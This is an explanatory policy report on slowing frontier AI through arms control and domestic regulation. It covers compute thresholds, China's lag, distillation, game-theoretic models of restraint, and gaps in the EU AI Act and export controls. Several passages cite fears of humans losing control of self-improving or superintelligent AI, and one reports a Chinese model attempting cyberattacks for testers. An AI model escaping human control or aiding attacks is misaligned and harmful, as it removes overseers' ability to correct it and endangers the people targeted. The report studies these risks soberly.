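# Arms control and domestic regulation as ways to slow dangerous AI development

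## What do arms control and domestic regulation mean for AI?

Governments can restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through arms control and domestic regulation. Arms control is an agreement between states to limit what they build, hold, test or use for military advantage, usually with some way to check compliance. Domestic regulation is the set of binding rules that a state, or a union of states such as the European Union, imposes on people and companies under its jurisdiction. Governments have long used arms control to limit warships, poison gas and nuclear missiles, and domestic regulation to govern banks, medicines and aircraft. Advocates of either approach for AI usually want to restrain frontier developers, the companies and state laboratories that train the most capable models.

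Many of those who want to slow these developers fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, including Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI is playing a growing part in building its own successors, which he thinks could outrun developers' ability to understand and control what they make. He also lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and says commercial competition can make the risks worse. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the races between companies and between superpowers are dangerous enough to justify a rapid détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control, as the physicist Steven Koonin reports in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research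 through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

Others dispute the need to slow AI development at all. Koonin grants that the concerns are real, but he weighs them against better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, and he calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they find the employees' case less clear beyond that point. Part of the disagreement is about how people would use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little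 sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that another year or two of work on alignment, which means getting models to pursue what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. This is the judgement of someone whose company trains such models, and nobody has a way to measure the reduction in advance.

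### Chips, training runs and weights

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In a training run, the developer repeatedly passes data through the model, adjusting the weights each time to improve the output. Post-training is further training of a model that already works, often for a particular kind of task and at much lower cost. Inference means using the finished model.

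Training and inference both consist of arithmetic. Compute is the amount of that arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. People also use the word for the specialised chips that do the work. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), 16 H100s, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia, would need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. The total is the number of chips times their speed times the duration, so a run of 10²³ FLOP would take 160 of these chips about a week, or 16 of them about ten weeks.

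*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats training compute as a key determinant of what a large model can do. This makes it appealing to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A regulator can work out the compute of a planned run before it starts, whereas the model's abilities become clear only afterwards. But compute is only a proxy for those abilities, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system. A fixed threshold also allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that rate held for frontier models,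 which is far from certain, a threshold left unchanged for three years would end up allowing models that had once needed 16 times as much compute.

Weights are harder to control than chips because they are files, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights of LLaMA, a language model that the US company Meta had tried to restrict, leaked onto the message board 4chan. Running a model once takes far less compute than training it, so Lamberth and Scharre regard training as the most effective stage at which to restrict access. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well, and that not training it in the first place would take far fewer resources.

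The same model serves civilian and military ends, which also complicates every proposal. Lamberth and Scharre liken AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and note that general-purpose models have abilities useful for cyber, chemical or biological attack by default. In Koonin's view, a data centre for advertising or weather forecasting differs only in degree from one that trains a language model. A limit on training therefore restricts the AI available to hospitals and software firms as well as armies.

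### Who makes the rule and who answers for a breach

The term "AI governance" often refers to any of five instruments. This report covers only two of them, arms control and domestic regulation.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who must obey | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | States, by agreement | The states that agreed | The other parties, or inspectors they appoint | Protest, sanctions, or an end to the other side's restraint |
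| Domestic regulation | A legislature or regulator | Persons and companies under its jurisdiction | Regulators, auditors and courts | Penalties or an order to stop |
| Voluntary company pledge | The company | The company, for as long as it chooses | The company, or outsiders it admits | Damage to its reputation |
| Export control | The exporting state | Sellers within its legal reach | The exporting state | Penalties for the seller |
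| Confidence-building measure | Rival states, voluntarily | Nobody, since it limits nothing | Usually nobody | Some loss of trust |

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth define arms control broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They use the term for agreements by which states control any stage in a weapon's life, from research to use in war. These agreements can cover "certain weapons, features of weapons, applications of weapons, or weapons delivery systems". The definition includes the ban on anti-personnel mines, the numerical limits of the US–Russian New START treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts access to nuclear weapons technology. An agreement need not be legally binding, or even explicit. Scharre and Lamberth include the restraint that the United States and the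 Soviet Union showed over neutron bombs without any formal agreement.

The definition of arms control is broad, but it is about weapons, and a frontier model is not a weapon in the way that a missile is. A cap on training runs fits the definition well if states adopt it because of what the models could do in a war or an arms race. It fits poorly if they adopt it only to prevent accidents, though rivals would face much the same problem of checking on each other. There are also fewer close precedents than there seem to be. The European treaties of 1868 to 1936 restricted particular weapons, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, but not chemistry or the combustion engine. A cap on training would restrict the underlying technology, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that states could contain AI in general, but they see more promise in restricting large-scale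 compute.

The sharpest contrast is in the table's last column, because no court or police force can make states comply. Before ratifying the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if another country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from such cases that states comply because they fear a response in kind, and that the legal status of an agreement matters little. Much of their evidence concerns conduct in wartime, where a breach is usually visible within days. Reciprocity would be less effective for AI development if a secret breach gave the cheat a lead that the other side could not close by resuming its own work.

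Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps a rule and judging whether that evidence is enough. It matters more between states than inside one, because a government can punish its own companies. In their outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act, three members of the US Congress proposed civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, says that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

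Anthropic has made one such promise, to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its employees, and its chief executive, Amodei, asks governments to require the same of its competitors. That requirement would turn the pledge into regulation, but until then Anthropic can withdraw it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to moderate. A pledge can also remain voluntary when a government is involved. Koonin describes a US executive order of June 2026 that allows developers to share models with federal evaluators but expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

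Export controls are domestic laws aimed at other countries. In October 2022, the US government placed restrictions on sellers of AI chips bound for China in order to hold China back without its agreement. The controls did not limit American training runs. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary exchange of information or a line of communication between rivals. One example is the incident-reporting hotline with China that Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Such a hotline may prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either side trains.

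### Rules on use and rules on development

Most AI regulation in force was never meant to slow AI development. Koonin separates rules on the use of AI, in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing, from rules on its development, meaning frontier research and the large-scale training that produces the next generation of models. He considers rules on use feasible and already under way. He argues that no single jurisdiction can constrain development, because it is a global activity, and that people who talk of "regulating AI" as one project make this much harder task seem as feasible as regulating use.

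The distinction is sound whether or not one shares Koonin's pessimism about development, and it applies to arms control as well. He favours narrow agreements on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and on AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems. States could fully comply with both agreements while their laboratories trained increasingly capable models.

The line between using AI and developing it is not always clear, however. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, raises the question of where to draw it in a discussion of a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. A company that uses its newest model for AI research is also developing its next model. As AI does more of that research, a rule on how developers may use their models internally becomes a rule on development, even if it doesn't mention training.

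### Ceilings, approvals and limits on growth

A rule can slow development in three main ways. The bluntest is a ceiling on training. In the regime that *The Closing Window* describes, states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, monitor chips to make sure nobody breaks the ban, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective. Without the limits on research, more efficient training methods could let developers approach the forbidden capabilities with runs below the threshold. A temporary pause sets the ceiling at the level developers have already reached.

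An approval rule requires a developer to get permission before taking the next step. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. How much such a rule slows development depends on how often the regulator refuses, how long it takes to decide, and which step needs approval. If only release does, a developer can keep training and can use the unreleased model to help build its successor.

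A pacing rule limits how fast capabilities, or the inputs to development, may grow. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Progress would continue more slowly, and the companies would keep earning money from their existing models. Amodei likewise insists that pacing does not mean halting progress.

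In practice these designs overlap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a limit on training compute that rises once a condition is met. The limit becomes a pacing rule if the condition is a date, and works much like an approval if the condition is proof of safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a restriction on the size of new training runs could slow development or stop it, depending on how strict it is.

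A disclosure duty, by contrast, does not necessarily slow development. The leading American examples are California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Before the two bills were enacted, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that they would require large developers to publish protocols explaining how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models. A developer could publish an accurate protocol, begin a training run ten times the size of its last the next day, and still fully comply with the duty to disclose. Publication might embarrass a careless company into delay, and a regulator needs this kind of information before it can enforce a ceiling, but the developer still decides how fast to proceed.

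## Can one country slow AI by acting alone?

A common objection to national limits on AI development is that a rival will ignore them and take the lead. American politicians of both parties make it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer's that a country behind China on AI will "fall behind everywhere". The objection sounds like one claim, but it rests on five:

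1. The rival is close enough to catch up while the limit is in force.
2. The rival's progress does not depend on the leader's, so it keeps its pace when the leader slows.
3. A lead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage.
4. Losing that lead would be worse than the dangers that slower development reduces.
5. The limit would cost the country's developers a lot of speed, or drive them abroad.

### How far China is behind

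Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those figures end in December 2025, and estimates for 2026 vary. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap. According to the broadcaster NDTV, it judged the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models from any country had lagged by an average of four months since January.

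In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, which led Axios to run the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that the gap could narrow to "weeks". But tests of hacking ability a week after the release showed Kimi K3 well behind the most capable US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for those models. In a second test, of 41 known software flaws, the best models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

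The most recent reports also don't give a single figure for the lag. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor took 93 days to match one closed US model, but also puts it 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on a separate index. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. Most of these estimates fall between three and nine months, and seven is still a reasonable figure for calculations. The estimates compare released models, so they leave out any that either side has not released.

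The gap in compute is much wider. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites estimates that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese chip production won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory meanwhile grows from nearly threefold to ninefold, so its lead in total compute output falls only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

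Despite this shortage, China has enough compute for some very large training runs, though it has much less left over for the experiments that precede them and for serving customers afterwards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates from satellite images and other evidence that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. If 16 H100s need a week for 10²² FLOP, then 81,000 could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a week. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Horinger could match that in about nine days if all its chips could work on a single run as efficiently as H100s do, which is optimistic.

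### How long the lead would last

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and halves its speed, while the rival carries on as before. The leader then makes only half a month's progress each month, so its lead shrinks by half a month every month and the rival catches up after 14 months. The table gives the same calculation for Epoch AI's minimum, average and maximum gaps.

| Leader's new speed | 4 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 14 months ahead |
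|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of normal | Caught after 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| Half of normal | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Full stop | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |

If the rival's pace is unaffected, the leader can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. Here that is seven months, less than the "year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment research. Slowing down partially instead of stopping does not increase the delay. Fourteen months at half speed delays the frontier by seven months, the same as a full stop lasting seven months. A country behind the frontier cannot delay it by restraining itself, so for now only the United States can slow the frontier alone.

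The delay is longer if the rival partly copies the leader. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying, and that half slows in proportion to the leader's progress, then the rival drops to three quarters speed when the leader drops to half speed. The gap closes by a quarter of a month each month, so the rival needs 28 months to catch up, and the total delay is 14 months. In general, the delay is the lead divided by the share of the rival's progress that is independent, so a rival that only copied would never catch up.

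Some copying does occur. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, its first model to reason at length before answering, it disclosed little about the method. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release was still informative because it proved the approach worked at scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Developers can also copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The Decoder, a technology news site, says distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

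Sources disagree about how much of China's progress depends on copying. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba. They warned that heavy reliance on the technique could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as only one of several factors, along with progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

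The best evidence of how much progress depends on copying comes from what happened when American companies made copying harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but missed the date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of the unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot switched suppliers when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. The share of progress that depends on copying is thus clearly above zero, but a handful of anonymous accounts can't show whether it is a tenth or a half. A tenth would turn a seven-month lead into a delay of about eight months, while a half would make the delay 14 months.

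A leading country can also slow its rival deliberately, without any agreement. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If that meant China developed AI half as fast, the United States could halve its own speed and keep its whole lead. The comparison is rough, because a model that takes twice as long to develop may also be a bigger step forward. The lead also depends on the United States keeping its current policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that favours the controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

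### What a lead is worth

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "regulation sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. On this view, each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The view depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri disputes. The first is that speed produces a durable lead. The second, the "low drag" assumption, concerns how much regulation holds back innovation. The third is that racing without safeguards brings a net strategic benefit.

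Abiri disputes that a lead would last, citing a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that narrowed from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Arbel and Tokson deny that there is a race. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, unlike the space race to the Moon, and that what one side discovers soon reaches the other through publications, distillation, hired researchers or theft. They accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but argue that these depend on factories and manufacturing know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

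This argument is convincing for any single advance but less so for the lead as a whole. Chinese developers have matched one American model after another, yet by Epoch AI's index the gap never fell below four months between 2023 and the end of 2025, because American developers kept improving theirs. A country that slows down gives up that lead. Even a few months can matter in a conflict if only one side's models can take over a target computer.

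A lead might last if an AI system became good enough to improve itself, since it could then pull further ahead every month. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen because returns on research usually diminish, and hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. They may be right, but many people want to slow AI precisely because they expect it to speed up its own development. If that happens, a lead would be most valuable in the same situation where continuing to race would be most dangerous.

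Abiri argues that unregulated AI brings no net strategic benefit because its dangers are not confined to the rival. They include cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Dropping safeguards at home makes each of these more likely, but keeping them does not restrain models built elsewhere. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when British and American testers asked, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within two weeks of release. American restraint would have affected that model only to the extent that Moonshot had copied American models.

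### When restraint pays

Whether losing the lead is worse than the dangers of racing depends partly on what the rival does. Game theorists describe such situations with payoff tables like those below, in which two countries each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. Each cell shows country A's payoff first and country B's second, and higher numbers are better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

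| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint. Trust does not help here, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still do better to race.

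The second table lowers only the payoff for racing against a country that restrains itself, from 4 to 2, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does. If *p* is the probability that B restrains itself, A's average payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so A should restrain itself if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

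Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of those who want to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Under these assumptions, they argue, even the leading state faces three dangers. Its rival may attack its data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, since the finished system could disable the rival's nuclear deterrent. The leading state may also lose control of the system, because a decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow too fast for methods of control to keep up. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country. The paper concludes that a state that wants to survive should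 prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone (their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit their argument). With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than about 11 per cent likely to restrain itself. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

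That low threshold depends heavily on giving a country that restrains itself alone a score of 0, only slightly worse than the 1 for a mutual race. Yet Katzke and Futerman also write that a state concerned with survival would regard being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that outcome scores −10 instead of 0, the required probability rises to 58 per cent, but it falls to zero if a mutual race also scores −10. The argument therefore depends on whether taking part in a race is nearly as bad as losing one, which can't be determined from the table.

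In their own counterexample, which illustrates the same difficulty, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that counts only these two risks will go ahead. It would hold back only if something reduced the chance of China doing so to below 10 per cent, or if it also gave enough weight to the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home.

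Much also depends on what governments want and believe. Katzke and Futerman assume, without argument, that states seek security rather than dominance. A government that wanted dominance, or was confident it could control the system, might value racing alone at 4, and its rival would then have good reason not to trust it. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China "keep racing" while expressing concern about the risks, but this doesn't show which table is right, because a mutual race is a stable outcome in both.

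The argument also applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman do not expect arms control to work for AI in general, because it has too many civilian uses. The prisoner's dilemma seems to better describe competition over ordinary commercial models, where a country profits from better AI whatever its rival does.

If superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a country seven months ahead can use that lead to slow down for a few months, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again before it is overtaken. The tables leave out this option because they assume both countries choose once, at the same time. The leading country would still need a way to tell whether its rival had slowed down, and inspections that could show this may expose military secrets.

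### Whether developers would leave

The remaining assumption is that regulation does little to slow developers. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation and that "investment flows toward regulated markets", since companies dislike uncertainty about liability. Much of the research behind this is about environmental law, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable evidence that a country can require safety tests or incident reports without falling behind, but it doesn't support the case for a ceiling on training, which is meant to slow developers.

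A stricter rule gives companies more reason to go elsewhere, and some have threatened to leave. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the coming regulations. But OpenAI is an American company, so leaving would have meant withdrawing its products from European customers, not moving its laboratory. Such a threat is little evidence of whether a developer would move its researchers to escape a limit on training.

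AI developers can move their computing abroad more easily than they can relocate. Chinese developers could not freely import the best American chips, so they rented them in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Business Times mentions a report that another firm ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Moonshot and Alibaba remained Chinese companies. They were avoiding American export controls, but a developer facing a limit on training at home could rent foreign chips in the same way.

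The United States is trying to close this route with its rule of November 2026. As KIberblick explains, anyone supplying US chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Chinese companies could still train some capable models within that limit. At the rate used above, 750 H100s would need about nine weeks for 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's leading model of late 2025. A newer model the size of Kimi K3 would probably take far longer. A domestic law that covered only data centres on national territory would have a similar gap, because developers could train abroad without moving their researchers. If the law applied to a company wherever it trained, the company itself would have to leave the country to avoid it.

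## Whom does each approach bind, and who escapes?

A national law binds the people and companies that the state can fine, imprison or shut out of its market. A treaty binds only the governments that consent to it, and each must then use its own laws to restrain its companies and citizens. The table applies this to the main groups that could develop or use dangerous AI.

| Actor | What one country's law can do | What a treaty can do | How the actor might escape |
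|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic companies | Bind them directly | Oblige their government to bind them | Move abroad or publish their weights |
| Foreign companies selling into the market | Set conditions for selling there | Oblige their own government to bind them, if it has signed | Stop selling there |
| The state's own military and intelligence services | Bind them, though legislatures often exempt them | Bind them, if the text covers them | Work in secret |
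| Foreign states that sign | Nothing directly | Bind them | Cheat or withdraw |
| Foreign states that do not sign | Deny them goods such as chips | Nothing directly, but members can jointly deny them goods | Smuggle chips or make their own |
| People who run downloaded weights | Punish those it can find on its territory | Oblige members to do the same | Run the model in private |

### Companies at home and abroad

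Domestic companies are the easiest to bind, because courts can reach their staff, offices and bank accounts. Koonin thinks the state still has less leverage over AI developers than over banks, which need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A developer that found supervision intolerable, he writes, "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". Relocating is slow, but a company can publish its weights in an afternoon, and no court could then recall them. Carrying out that threat would be costly for Anthropic or OpenAI, though, because they would be giving away the product they sell.

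A treaty usually binds companies only through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to criminalize the banned activities on its territory. The United States joined that year, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and American chemical companies did not submit their first declarations until 2000. An AI treaty could leave a similar delay between when a government commits and when its companies have to comply.

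A country can also bind foreign companies that want customers there. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). It also applies to foreign companies if somebody in the EU uses the output of their AI system (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). An American company that screens job applicants for a German employer from a data centre in Virginia therefore falls under the Act. According to White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024), a company can be a provider even if it charges nothing, so a Chinese developer that offers its model to Europeans for free is covered too.

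This gives the EU power over sales but only indirect power over training. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that research, development and prototyping before a release fall outside the Act. A developer that wants European customers has to prepare its model to meet the rules. But a developer could train a model in Texas, keep it and its output out of Europe, and use it to build a successor without coming under the Act.

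Other large markets offer similar leverage. Nvidia accepted "non-public" conditions from Chinese regulators to get an important deal approved, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026). The United States can also threaten foreign companies with sanctions, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did in July 2026 to Chinese companies he accused of "industrial-scale distillation attacks" on American models, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Such threats work only on companies that need American banks, suppliers or customers.

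### Armies and intelligence services

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the exemption is justified because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states and because military activity is already subject to public international law.

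The rules are less clear when soldiers and civilians use the same model. The article exempts systems used "exclusively" for military or security purposes, but according to the part of the preamble that DATUREX reproduces, a product sold to civilians also falls outside the Act when an army uses it. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, the Act handles such complications poorly and could add to legal uncertainty. A developer that sells one model to both hospitals and armies would still have duties for its civilian use. The larger gap is that a laboratory that trains models only for the military could exceed any limit that applied to its civilian competitors.

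A legislature could close this gap by restricting its own country's armed forces, but few would want to while a rival's forces remained unrestricted. A treaty can make the restriction mutual, which is the strongest reason to prefer one for military programmes. But governments can exempt their armed forces from treaties too. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and does not require members to apply it to national security.

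### States that sign and states that do not

A treaty places no duties on states that stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons.

A treaty on frontier training would need far fewer member states to be useful. If the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent, an agreement between the two would cover roughly 85 per cent of it. But the share outside the agreement would probably grow as developers looked for somewhere to train without limits.

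Treaty members can press other countries to join by restricting trade with them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars its members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. An AI treaty could bar sales of chips to non-members. Most countries have no other source of advanced chips, and the ban would hurt even China, because Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's.

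### Export controls and smuggled chips

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrain Chinese developers without their consent. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should rely on such controls instead of a treaty. They want America and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access for as long as they can.

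Export controls on chips seem to hold China back. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, or about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. Including them would raise China's share to about 8 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the share at about an eighth, partly because it also counts chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud.

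The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculated it in two ways. One started from alleged cases of diversion, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but each depends on a guess about how much smuggling stays hidden. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court had ruled on the allegations in either case when Epoch AI published its estimate.

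The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to follow a chip after its sale. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though the discrepancy does not prove it.

In December 2026, committees of the US Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about such cases. In a prepared statement for a closed House interview on 1 December, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang had admitted under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee also said that Huang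 had "recanted" (Curi 2026, *Willful blindness*). On 3 December, Huang made the concession in public before the Senate Banking Committee, according to the headline of Yormick (2026), *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted*.

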